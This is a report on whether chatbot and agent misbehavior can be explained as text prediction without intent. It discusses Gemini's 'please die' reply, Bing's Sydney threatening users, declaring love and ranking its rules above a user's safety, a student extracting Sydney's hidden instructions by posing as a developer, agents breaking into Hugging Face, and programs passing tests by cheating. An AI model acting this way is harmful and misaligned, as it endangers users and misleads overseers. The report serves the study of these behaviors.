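# Explaining Language-Model Misbehavior as Text Prediction Without Intent

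## What does it mean to say a chatbot only predicts text?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Companies build language models into chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and into AI agents, which use a model's output to run programs or send messages. Microsoft's chatbot Sydney threatened users in 2023, and in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A common response to such incidents is that nobody should look for a purpose behind them, because the system only predicts text. This reading is deflationary because it explains what a system did while denying that the system had any intent or goals.

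The text-prediction reading also has to explain smaller cases. In November 2024, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan was using Google's Gemini for homework about the problems of aging adults when, according to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, it called him a burden on society and finished with "You are a stain on the universe. Please die. Please." Google told CBS News that "large language models can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses", that the reply violated its policies, and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. A spokesperson told Information Age, a publication of the Australian Computer Society, that it appeared to be "an isolated incident, specific to this conversation".

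The student's sister, who was next to him at the time, objected that such a message could push a lonely person who was considering self-harm to act on it. She and Google could both be right, since a message can be dangerous with no purpose behind it. But "non-sensical" describes the reply poorly. Its sentences were grammatical and the insults built up to a single instruction, though none of it was connected to the homework.

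### From probabilities to actions

Developers begin by splitting text into tokens, each about as long as a word. In pretraining, the first phase of training, the model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training software compares this output with the token that actually came next. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the aim is to minimize cross-entropy. For each token, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it.

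In an invented example, the text so far is "Thank you for the question. You are" and only three tokens can follow. The model gives "right" a probability of 0.70, "welcome" 0.29 and "worthless" 0.01. If the training text continues with "right", the penalty is −ln 0.70, or about 0.36. If it continues with "worthless", the penalty is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, and the software adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that "worthless" becomes a little more probable after text like this.

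After training, the weights stay fixed and the software uses the model's probabilities to pick each token. It can take the most probable token, which here gives "right" every time, or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Before a random draw, the software can sharpen or flatten the probabilities with a setting called temperature, T. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one.

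| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 85.3% | 70% | 56.7% |
| welcome | 14.6% | 29% | 36.5% |
| worthless | 0.02% | 1% | 6.8% |

The model adds the chosen token to the text and computes new probabilities for the next one. If it draws "worthless", the most probable next tokens are those that tend to follow insults, so a single improbable draw can set the tone for a whole paragraph. If such a draw has a one-in-a-million chance per reply, a product that gives a hundred million replies will produce about a hundred of them. A reply like Gemini's can arise this way, although something earlier in the conversation may also have made hostile text more probable. Google's statements do not establish which happened.

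A model fresh from pretraining makes a poor assistant. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a column from early 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, a small, old model with no training beyond pretraining. GPT-2 continued with made-up details about a president who resigned under fire. To turn a pretrained model into an assistant, developers post-train it on example instructions with good responses. They then apply reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, and here they reward responses that human raters prefer. In the invented case, post-training might cut the probability of "worthless" from one in a hundred to one in a million. Lin stresses that these steps change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so developers cannot simply remove the training like a filter.

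Piper says the finished assistant does more than predict text. One reader replied under the column that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution of predictions, and that every language model remains a next-token predictor at every stage. The reader is right about the mechanism, since the assistant still produces one token at a time from a list of probabilities. But the meaning of "predict" changes during training. After pretraining, the 0.70 for "right" estimates how often human text would continue that way. After reinforcement learning, it is just the chance that the system will write "right", which training has raised or lowered according to what earned a reward. *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026) similarly argues that the phrase refers to the first stage of training and misdescribes the finished system.

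In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) compare the way post-training changes a language model to the history of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner. Its maker started selling it as a toy and then reworked it to be a better one, with colors and molds, so it is now a toy. They argue that WD-40 is still a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because the company does not seem to have reworked the basic product for that use. Chatbots are more like Play-Doh, because post-training reworks them for their new use.

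Predicted text can also lead to action. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command in an agreed format, such as one to open a file. A surrounding program carries out the command and adds the result to the text so far, and the model continues from there. Each pass is still next-token prediction, as Lin notes, but the loop as a whole can work as a decision-making controller. GeneGPT, which connects a language model to online genomics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, distrusts talk of what models believe, but writes that a machine whose text executes code "has produced action in the world, whether it has intent or not".

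### Five claims in one phrase

So "it predicts text" is accurate about each single step. The trouble lies in "only", which people use to deny quite different things:

- The system feels nothing.
- It understands nothing.
- It has no intent.
- It is not goal-directed.
- Its behavior is no warning about later systems.

Each of these needs its own argument, because the mechanism alone establishes none of them. One reason is that "it was predicting text" fits every output equally well. If Gemini had given the student a useful paragraph about home care, that would also have been next-token prediction. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) object that such explanations are given after the event and don't help us predict behavior. They also doubt that explanations at different levels compete. A description of someone's nerve cells does not show that the person had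 no reason for acting, and anyone who thinks that matrix multiplication rules out reasons in a language model needs to explain why the two cases differ.

Scott Alexander makes a similar argument in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person working on a math problem is not thinking about either. In the same way, a training objective does not determine what happens inside the trained network. This seems correct, and it rebuts a bad argument that language models lack reasons and goals, but it is not an argument that they have them.

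A chatbot's reports of feeling are weak evidence that it feels anything, because developers train models on a great many human descriptions of experience, and a model would write such descriptions whether or not it felt anything. Concluding that it feels nothing also requires a theory of which systems can feel. People who deny that chatbots understand language often call them "stochastic parrots", a term from a 2021 paper which argued that language models stitch together likely word sequences without reference to meaning. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber treat this as a separate claim from next-token prediction, since a mechanism that predicts words could in principle also be sensitive to what they mean. Lin credits current models with substantial functional understanding in bounded domains, but denies that they have embodied, experiential understanding.

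The claim about later systems matters most in practice, and people often don't argue for it. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber observe that if everyone believed AI systems were just next-token predictors, it would be hard to see why they might pose an existential threat. But a failure is a warning if its cause will still be present in later systems. A car with faulty brakes intends nothing, yet next year's car will have the same fault if the factory keeps the design. If Gemini's reply came from an unlucky draw, better post-training may make such draws extremely rare, but if something in the training made hostile replies more likely, more training of the same kind could make the problem worse.

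The rest of this report is about whether chatbots have intent, whether they pursue goals, and how much value an incident has as a warning. It covers feeling and understanding only where an argument depends on them.

### Intent and goal-directedness

A system has intent, as the term is used here, if it represents a reason for acting and that reason guides what it does. A system is goal-directed if it tends toward the same result by different routes when circumstances change, whether or not it feels or understands anything.

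A thermostat is barely goal-directed. It brings a room back to 20 degrees after someone opens a window, but it can only do this by switching the boiler, and it has no alternative if the boiler breaks. It also has no intent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues in *True Believers* (1981) that a thermostat has no concept of heat, because the same mechanism, attached to other devices, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

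A chess engine is strongly goal-directed within its game. If one line of attack is blocked, it finds another. An engine that searches ahead also chooses moves for the positions they lead to, so it arguably has intent in a thin sense, confined to the board. A person can represent reasons about almost anything, weigh winning against letting a child win, and give up the goal of winning altogether. Intent does not require a lasting goal, since someone who insults a stranger once, out of spite, has a reason and may never do it again.

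By these definitions, the Gemini reply gives no evidence of goal-directedness, because a single message cannot show a system reaching the same result by another route. Intent is harder to judge, because even a single act can have a reason behind it, and we cannot tell from the text whether anything in the model served as that reason.

Researchers have begun to measure goal-directedness in language models. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define it as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", which separates it from skill. Their formula is

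GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the model's average score on a task, R₀ the score from random choices, and R* the score it would reach if it made full use of its abilities. If random choices earn 10 points, full use would earn 20 and the model earns 16, its goal-directedness is 0.6. In one task the models had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks, using an instrument that gave noisy readings of each block's height. Models often took too few readings, although most could estimate heights reasonably well when that was the whole task. Most of the models, which date from spring 2025 or earlier, fell short of a full score of 1. Those results are old by now, but the distinction between failing and not trying hard is still useful.

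A maze experiment comes closer to the definition of goal-directedness. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes to a goal square. Its performance did not change significantly when they rotated or mirrored a maze, or swapped the start and the goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward it. A learned association between keys and progress seems to have competed with the assigned goal.

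Arghal and colleagues also examined the network's internal activity and recovered a rough map of where the agent and the goal were. The agent's moves broadly agreed with this map. This evidence bears on intent because it concerns what the system represents and whether that guides its actions. But the researchers had put the goal in the prompt, so the result is only weak evidence about goals that nobody assigned. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions the assumptions behind both watching behavior and searching for goals in a model's internal states.

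*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. One can take the physical stance and work out the computer's next state from its present state and the laws of physics, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. One can take the design stance and rely on what its makers built it to do, assuming that it works. Or one can take the intentional stance, which treats the computer as a rational agent with information and goals, and ask which move would serve those goals best, without first deciding what the computer has inside. The choice is pragmatic, and an opponent, a redesigner and a repairman may each take a different stance toward the same machine. Dennett also separates "intentional" in this sense from what someone intends to do, so a successful prediction from the intentional stance does not by itself establish intent. Some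 of these predictions also tell us nothing new. *True Believers* notes that one could say a lectern wants to stay where it is, but we could already predict that it would stay there.

The intentional stance is of little use for the Gemini reply. If the chatbot had wanted to hurt the student, it should have sent other hostile messages, but Google described an isolated incident. The design stance would have predicted a helpful answer about aging adults. In Dennett's scheme, it cannot predict malfunctions, which requires looking at how the machine works, here the next-word probabilities and the random draw from them. The intentional stance is more useful for agents that carry out long tasks. Piper finds that the best way to predict what Claude will do on a computer is to ask what a very smart, very motivated human would do. Even Salvaggio often finds it useful to ask what a model is trying to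 do, so long as its designers also ask where the "trying" came from.

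## Does the stochastic parrot argument rule out goals?

The best-known argument against reading a mind into chatbots is associated with the phrase "stochastic parrot". Bender, Gebru and colleagues coined it in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), when few people outside research had used a language model. Their argument was about meaning. Many people now take the phrase to imply that a language model cannot want or pursue anything, but that conclusion requires extra premises.

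### The octopus and the parrot

Half of the argument comes from an earlier paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. They distinguish the forms of a language, such as sounds or letters, from its meaning. They define meaning as the relation between those forms and communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to get across. This intent usually concerns something outside language. For example, someone who says "open the window" wants a window opened.

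In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers live alone on separate islands and write to each other by undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and starts with no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how the second islander will answer the first. One day it feels lonely, so it cuts the cable and answers in the second islander's place. Small talk goes well. When the first islander sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for an opinion, the octopus replies convincingly with the kind of praise that usually followed such news. Then the first islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with only some sticks to hand. The octopus has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears or sticks, so it cannot work out an answer.

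Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2 and got no helpful reply. A current chatbot would give usable advice, but that does not refute the argument, because its training data contain plenty of advice about bears. For the same reason, the bear message is a poor test today.

The 2021 paper adds a claim about readers. Together, the two papers argue as follows:

1. A language pairs forms with meanings.
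2. The training data of a language model contain only forms.
3. Nothing can learn the pairing from forms alone, as the octopus illustrates.
4. So a language model has no access to meaning, and its text does not rest on a communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's mind.
5. People interpret any fluent text in their own language as though someone meant it.
6. So when readers find meaning and intent in a model's text, they have supplied these themselves.

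A language model, on this view, combines forms according to their probabilities "without any reference to meaning", as a parrot does.

Some critics dispute the claim that the training data contain only forms. segyges, in *polly wants a better argument*, points out that researchers were training captioning systems on pictures and their descriptions by 2015, and that OpenAI announced CLIP, which learns from images and text together, two months before the parrot paper appeared. Agents also receive error messages and test results from the programs they run. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, a sentence-by-sentence reading of the parrot passage, answers that a model with access to a live train timetable still receives only text about the train. This answer seems inadequate. A person who checks the same timetable also receives only text, but learns something about the train because the text changes when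 the train leaves.

Even if the argument is sound, it contains no claim about goals. Its closest concept is communicative intent, which Bender and colleagues understand narrowly. In a footnote, they deny that a larger system shows communicative intent when it steers a model's text toward a certain style or topic. They suggest that one test is whether the system, or the organization that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. A chess engine is strongly goal-directed, even though it isn't accountable for anything and doesn't communicate with its opponent. The octopus is an even better example, because it has no idea what the islanders' words mean but still cuts a cable and impersonates someone to get the company it wants.

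The argument rules out goals in language models only with the added premise that a system must mean what it says to have goals. Neither paper defends that premise, and the octopus example counts against it. The argument does apply to messages such as the one Gemini sent to the student in Michigan. If the argument is sound, the chatbot was not telling him anything, even though the reply read like hatred. But the argument leaves open why an agent deleted a file, because deleting a file doesn't involve telling anyone anything.

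### What the phrase was for

Bender and colleagues treat the lack of meaning in a language model's text as part of the danger. Much of their paper concerns the energy and money that large models consume and the prejudice in their training data, and the parrot passage leads into a list of harms. They argue that people take fluent text for someone's considered words when nobody meant anything by it. They cite a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after a translation program turned the "good morning" in his Facebook post into "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew. They also cite researchers who got GPT-3 to write as a conspiracy theorist, which would give extremists an easy way to fill their recruitment boards. Someone who dismisses a threatening message as "just a stochastic parrot" is therefore using the phrase to reassure, contrary to the paper's purpose.

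Bender has objected to several later uses of the phrase. *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025) records an interview in which she says that the phrase is better understood through the verb "to parrot" than through the bird, since real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives. "Stochastic" means random according to a probability distribution, so the phrase still applies to a model that produces a sentence found nowhere in its training data. She also dislikes the phrase's use as an insult. People deeply invested in AI took it as an attack on the systems, and some then applied it to humans, as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman did when he tweeted "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender thinks this belittles people, who always deal with form and meaning together when they use language. She does hold a broader view herself, saying in the interview that the phrase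 means a language model has no inner life, "which is true". But that claim needs a separate argument, because parrots can repeat words without understanding them and, by her own account, they have inner lives.

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "AI" lumps together unrelated technologies, from chess programs to software that predicts the shapes of proteins. If she is right, the slogan "AI is a stochastic parrot" stretches a claim about language models to cover these other technologies. The same year, Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, rejected that slogan in the title of an article. In a public exchange with Salvaggio, reproduced in Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*, Bender said that she had been tracking how people talk about stochastic parrots and had replied to several misconceptions. She also thought misogyny had something to do with the phrase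 becoming a shibboleth.

### From one parrot to a flock

The image of a parrot suits a chatbot better than an agent, because an agent also takes actions. In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, Salvaggio (2026) extends the image by describing an agentic system as a stack of parrots with interacting outputs, which he calls a stochastic flock. People who used to read thoughtful intent into text are now tempted to read it into code. Salvaggio thinks critics who call agents useless miss the point, since systems that didn't work would threaten nobody's job. He worries more about errors that accumulate unnoticed. For example, a town might use generated code to schedule its trash collection and discover that the scheduler depends on a spreadsheet that it deletes every night.

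In a talk to designers at Berkeley a month later, *Toward a Critical Agentic Systems Design Practice*, Salvaggio granted that these systems can produce words and decisions that have meaning for us, but said that "there is nobody there to mean it". He still attributed goals to them, describing agents as steered by tensions between competing sets of goals from the base model, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. He reasonably places the origin of these goals outside the agent, but an employee's goals at work also come largely from someone else and still explain what the employee does. In *Models Don't Go Rogue*, Salvaggio (2026) adds that a thousand agents may be one model run a thousand times, and that the copies converge on whatever training has optimized them for.

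*Stochastic flock* (Making Science Public, 2026) quotes a Bluesky commenter who objected that the new metaphor concedes too much. A flock of starlings does what no single bird intends, so speaking of a flock readmits the behavior that the parrot metaphor denied. I think the concession is narrower. Starlings can wheel together because each bird responds to its neighbors, without the flock having any purpose, but the flock's path does not follow from a description of one bird. Likewise, an agent's run may keep returning to the same result after setbacks even if every step is text prediction.

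Cybernetic Forests reports that Salvaggio stepped back from using the parrot image for agents, partly because people who hear it often stop listening. He also quibbles with the phrase "without any reference to meaning", since some fields, such as media studies, define meaning in ways that would cover what language models do.

The parrot image fits reinforcement learning even less well. Salvaggio finds the parrot passage hardest to accept where it says that the text reflects no model of the reader's mind, because a whole industry tunes these systems to an imagined reader. He writes that when human raters recommend certain answers, they cultivate a set of responses in the model. On this account, the chatbot parrots responses that raters and companies have selected, and any intent behind the selection is theirs. The model can reproduce the outward form of sharing a thought without having one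 to share, just as "a dog can go to church, but it cannot be Catholic". This account describes training well when people judge the answers, but it is less convincing when the reward comes from an automatic test.

### What predicting text can produce

A training objective scores only the network's outputs, and very different mechanisms can earn the same score. This is a problem for another argument that language models have no goals, which is based on training rather than meaning. It holds that because developers trained the model to predict text, predicting text is all it does.

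Suppose that the training text contains 100,000 of the million possible sums of two whole numbers between 0 and 999. One network might store the answers in something like a table, while another learns to add. Both can predict the sums in the training text perfectly, with a penalty of zero. On a new sum, the network that adds still has a penalty of zero, but the network with the table has a penalty of ln 1,999, or about 7.6, if it spreads its probability evenly over the 1,999 possible answers. Training therefore favors addition if it keeps supplying new sums, though a table is enough if the same sums repeat. Someone who knows only that the network was trained to predict text cannot tell which mechanism it uses.

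Grzankowski and colleagues make a similar point in *Deflating Deflationism*. Next-token prediction is a very general description that covers many different tasks, including some in arithmetic and logic. Nothing about the objective prevents a network from learning logic, though it might fail to do so from its training data.

Much of the text that a model learns to predict was written by people who wanted something. A tenant who wants a deposit back, for example, mentions the clean oven because it helps their case. A predictor that tracks what the tenant wants should guess the next sentence better than one that only tracks which words go together. Jacob Andreas argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that language models do this in a narrow sense. They infer properties of a writer who might have produced the text so far, including beliefs and goals, and these inferences shape the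 text that follows.

In 2017, OpenAI researchers trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found that one unit inside it tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. They could make the network write favorable or unfavorable reviews by fixing the value of that unit.

Representing someone's purpose is different from having it. A novelist can work out a murderer's plans in detail without wanting anyone dead, and defenders of the role-play reading say a language model relates to its characters in a similar way. Still, if Andreas is right, a system trained only to predict text can come to represent purposes, and these representations can guide what it writes.

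### Choosing the rhyme first

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in 2025, describes a clear example of such guidance. The researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, wrote rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found activity in the network that corresponded to "rabbit" before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

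When they then suppressed the part of that activity that corresponded to "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they inserted activity that corresponded to "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme.

Without its representation of "rabbit", the model still reached a rhyme by writing a different sentence that ended in a different word. This is goal-directed behavior on a tiny scale. Changing the representation of the last word to "green" also changed the words leading up to it, which shows that the model was using that representation to write the line. Next-token prediction doesn't prevent this kind of planning and may well encourage it, because a network that has already settled on "rabbit" can better predict "starving".

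The experiment shows that a system that produces one token at a time can aim at something further ahead. It does not show that the model had aims of its own, since this aim came from the request for a couplet and was achieved by the end of the line.

### Rewards for results

In pretraining, the model's penalty depends on what a human writer wrote next. When developers use reinforcement learning on programming tasks, the reward can depend solely on whether the program passes its tests, regardless of how closely it resembles human text.

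Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. If y is a method of solving the task, the best balance between reward and penalty is

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) × e^(R(y)/β)

where p_old is the probability of the method before this training, R is its average reward and β is the strength of the penalty. In an invented example, a model uses a common method 90% of the time and a rare one 10% of the time. The common method passes the tests in 10% of attempts and the rare one in 90%. With β = 1, the share of the rare method rises from 10% to about 20%. With β = 0.2 it rises to 86%, and with β = 0.1 to 99.7%.

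A deflationist can point to p_old in this formula. Training of this kind reweights what the model might have written anyway, and a method with a probability of zero would stay at zero. This fits Salvaggio's picture of a parrot whose repertoire someone else has selected. But the other factor depends only on results. A method that people hardly ever write down will become the model's usual one if it scores well enough, and a program that passes the tests by cheating gets the same reward as one that does the job. A long solution can also be new as a whole even if each of its steps was fairly likely.

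A model trained on results doesn't necessarily have a goal. Training may leave it with a collection of habits that happened to be rewarded, much like the maze agent's preference for useless keys. Habits and a goal can earn the same reward while the tasks stay the same, but they lead to different behavior when circumstances change, so researchers can look for a goal by testing the model under changed conditions.

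### Explaining the mind away

Deflationists sometimes use an argument that Grzankowski and colleagues call the robustness strategy and illustrate with a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's. The tutor will suspect that the student has memorized the answers. Similarly, if a model passes a test of some ability but fails when someone rewords the questions, the ability is no longer the best explanation of the pass.

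They accept this reasoning but think it is rarely conclusive, because a failure can have other causes. Language models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as letters, which is more like poor eyesight than an inability to count. People also fail in predictable ways. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, without noticing that it was Noah. Models made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says the injured boy is their son. The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and models still gave it for versions in which the mother had died.

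A deflationist can reply that such excuses must have a limit, because if every success counts as ability and every failure as a slip, no result could count against the ability. Grzankowski and colleagues allow that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors would be strong evidence, and they admit that it is hard to say how new a question must be to rule out memorization. The strategy is better justified for goals than for understanding, because being goal-directed consists in coping with changed circumstances. A tester can say beforehand which obstacles a system with a certain goal should get around, and then put them in its way. But the result may count against the deflationist, as it did when the maze agent met a locked door.

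The other approach, which Grzankowski and colleagues call the etiological strategy, appeals to what causes a model's behavior, either how developers trained it or how it computes its output. These causes are sometimes meant to show that a mental explanation is unnecessary, as with a chatbot's reports of feeling, and sometimes to rule one out. The parrot argument is meant to rule one out. According to this argument, training on form is the wrong kind of training to produce understanding, so understanding cannot be what produces the fluent text.

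A deflationary explanation makes a mental one unnecessary only if the two compete and the deflationary one is better. Grzankowski and colleagues think deflationists can plausibly show this for reports of experience, but are not persuaded that they can for abilities such as reasoning. The deflationary explanation assumes less, but it predicts too little to be better for that reason alone. If a model passes a test that requires keeping track of a character's false belief, for example, the hypothesis that it can represent other people's beliefs at least predicts that it will pass other tests of that kind.

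They object that the parrot argument depends on a negative claim that nobody has established. Citing Andreas, they find it plausible that models learn to represent human beliefs and intentions as they learn to predict text, and especially plausible for models trained on estimates of human preferences. They call their position modest inflationism. They allow that a language model may have beliefs and desires in an undemanding sense, but they are much more cautious about consciousness. In the undemanding sense, a desire is an internal state that represents something and helps produce behavior in the way we expect a desire to.

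A deflationist can reply in several ways. Showing that a model could plausibly represent someone's intentions does not show that it does, and anyone who credits it with a mental state needs evidence too. Modest inflationism also gives weight to how readily people speak of chatbots as having beliefs and desires, a habit that Bender and colleagues warn about. And Grzankowski and colleagues concede that their undemanding view may be false as an account of human belief, so a deflationist may question how much it establishes when "desire" means so little. But this undemanding sense is enough for the question of goals, since the definition of intent used here requires nothing richer. The rhyme experiment also shows that researchers can look for the relevant internal states and alter them.

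A deflationist would do better to name a specific source for a specific behavior than to appeal to text prediction in general. "It was continuing a familiar story about a machine that refuses to let people switch it off" is much easier to refute than "it was predicting text", because the first implies that the agent will behave differently once researchers remove the elements of that story from the prompt.

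## What does it mean to say a chatbot was playing a character?

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and opened it to a limited group of testers. Within days, they were posting conversations in which the chatbot quarreled with them, threatened them or declared its love. It sometimes called itself Sydney, a code name from its development. Some commentators said it was just autocomplete. Others said, more specifically, that it had begun playing a character like those in its training data. This explanation accounts for much of what Sydney wrote, but people draw two different conclusions from it about goals.

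### What Sydney wrote

The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *Bing*, collected several of the early conversations. One tester asked where the new Avatar film was showing, and the chatbot replied that it would not be out until December 2022. Asked for the date, the chatbot gave one in February 2023. When the tester pointed out the contradiction, it changed the year to 2022, stuck to it, and suggested that the tester's phone might have a virus. "You have not been a good user," it wrote, and asked for an apology. When another tester showed the chatbot that it could not recall an earlier conversation, it wrote that this made it feel sad and scared, and asked, "Why do I have to be Bing Search?"

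Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, posed as an OpenAI developer to get the chatbot to print its hidden instructions, and tweeted about them. He later asked for its honest opinion of him, and whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him. The chatbot searched the web for his name and described him as a potential threat to its integrity and safety. It wrote that its rules were more important than not harming him, that it would not harm him unless he harmed it first, and that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again.

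The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose (2023) described the best-known conversation, which lasted two hours, in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* and published the transcript. At first the chatbot wrote that it felt good about its rules and did not want to change any. Then Roose brought up Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of the mind where people hide their darkest traits, and asked the chatbot to tap into its own and be as unfiltered as possible. It agreed, adding that this was an experiment and not its real self, and wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free, powerful and alive. When Roose asked what destructive acts its shadow self might enjoy, it listed hacking and spreading propaganda, and a safety filter deleted the message. He kept pressing, and it called him pushy and manipulative.

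After about an hour, the chatbot told Roose that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. When he said he was happily married, it replied that he and his wife did not love each other and that their Valentine's Day dinner had been boring. He changed the subject and asked for help buying a rake. The chatbot helped him and provided links, then went back to asking for his love.

### Explanations at the time

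GeekWire reported that Microsoft published its own explanation, *The new Bing & Edge*, on the Wednesday night, before Roose's column came out. Microsoft wrote that chats of fifteen or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke answers outside its intended tone. The company thought that long chats confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the person asking. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose he did not know why the chatbot had confessed its love. Microsoft soon limited conversations to six turns and let users choose between more precise and more creative answers.

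Reflected tone explains the shadow-self passage well. Document Journal (2023) pointed out that the line about wanting to be alive looked more ominous in screenshots that left out the request that prompted it. The love declaration is harder to explain this way, because Roose wrote that it came out of nowhere and he tried to stop it, although the transcript shows that he had earlier urged the chatbot to keep going "as a friend" and told it that he trusted and liked it. He was answering a message that ended by asking whether he believed, trusted and liked the chatbot. Its last message of the night ended with the same three questions, so repetition may partly explain why it persisted. Neither reflected tone nor repetition explains why friendliness turned into romance.

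James Vincent (2023) called such chatbots "just autocomplete systems trained on our own stories about superintelligent AI" in *Introducing the AI Mirror Test, which very smart people keep failing*, published in The Verge. Willison wrote that the exchange about memory was a language model predicting tokens after training on too much bad science fiction, not an AI having an existential crisis. Both were mainly denying that the chatbot felt anything, and Roose denied this too. Nothing in the transcripts shows that they were wrong, but whether Sydney was pursuing a goal is a separate question.

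Sean McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, compared the chatbot to an improvising comedian, who accepts whatever premise a partner offers and builds on it. He attributed every reply in the Roose transcript to the hidden instructions, the earlier messages or the statistics of human speech on the internet. A familiar pattern can override an instruction. McGregor asked ChatGPT never to answer him with the phrase "two bits", and it agreed. He then typed "Shave and a haircut", the first half of a well-known jingle, and it answered with the phrase anyway.

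The threat to von Hagen supports this account. Bing's hidden instructions described its rules as "confidential and permanent" and listed ways to handle a harmful request, such as doing a similar but harmless task. The threatening reply used the same phrase and went through the same list. Von Hagen's question introduced the conflict between protecting the rules and sparing him. However, the statistics of human speech could explain almost any reply, so an account that relies on them needs to narrow down which patterns a model will follow and when.

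### The simulator and its characters

The pseudonymous writer Janus had proposed such an account in the essay *Simulators* (2022), five months before Sydney appeared. According to Astral Codex Ten, earlier writers on AI safety had imagined agents that pursue a goal unprompted, genies that follow orders, and oracles that answer questions. Janus argued that models such as GPT-3 were none of these. The essay distinguishes the simulator, the trained network, from its simulacra, the characters and other things that the network's text describes.

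Janus compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern people with opposite aims without sharing those aims. Likewise, a language model can write a smuggler who plans a route across four borders and, just as easily, the guard who catches him. Janus calls the general claim the prediction orthogonality thesis: a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal, at any level of skill within the model's limits.

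The characters' goals still matter. Janus writes that these characters can plan, test hypotheses and persuade people, and that it would be undignified to gloss over them on the grounds that the network "only cares about predicting the next word". But Janus denies that the network wants what its characters want.

Janus thinks that nothing stands behind the character, partly because of how models are pretrained. During pretraining, the model's output never affects the text it receives next, so the training cannot reward it for steering events. This reason does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the reward depends on the results of the model's own output.

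*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) turned these ideas into a vocabulary for describing chatbots and used Sydney as an example. A company places a hidden prompt before each conversation that describes a character, usually a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text as that character would speak. But the prompt is short, and the conversation keeps adding to it or overriding it, so a user can unintentionally lead the model to play a different character. The available characters come from the training data, which include many rejected lovers and many machines that attack people to protect themselves.

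An actor with a script knows the part in advance. Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot is more like an improviser who has not settled on one. At any moment many characters are compatible with the conversation so far, and the model's next-token probabilities reflect all of them. They call this a superposition of simulacra and define it as a probability distribution over characters. One can write the idea as

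P(character | conversation) ∝ P(character) × P(conversation | character)

so a character gains probability when the conversation is one that it would be likely to have.

In an invented example, a chatbot's hidden prompt makes it 99% likely that the chatbot is playing a helpful search assistant and 1% likely that it is playing a machine that longs to be free. Each exchange in a personal conversation is 1.5 times as likely if the character is the machine as if it is the assistant. The probability of the machine rises to about 10% after six exchanges and 82% after fifteen. Small shifts accumulate, which may be why Sydney's oddest replies came in long chats and why a limit of six turns could help. The chatbot's own replies also contribute, because one message in the machine's voice makes the next more likely.

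### Twenty questions

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A person who plays fairly chooses an object at the start. A chatbot told to think of one may choose nothing and just give answers consistent with its earlier ones. Suppose it has said that the object is metal, fits in a pocket and is not money. A key, a paper clip and a thimble would all match these answers.

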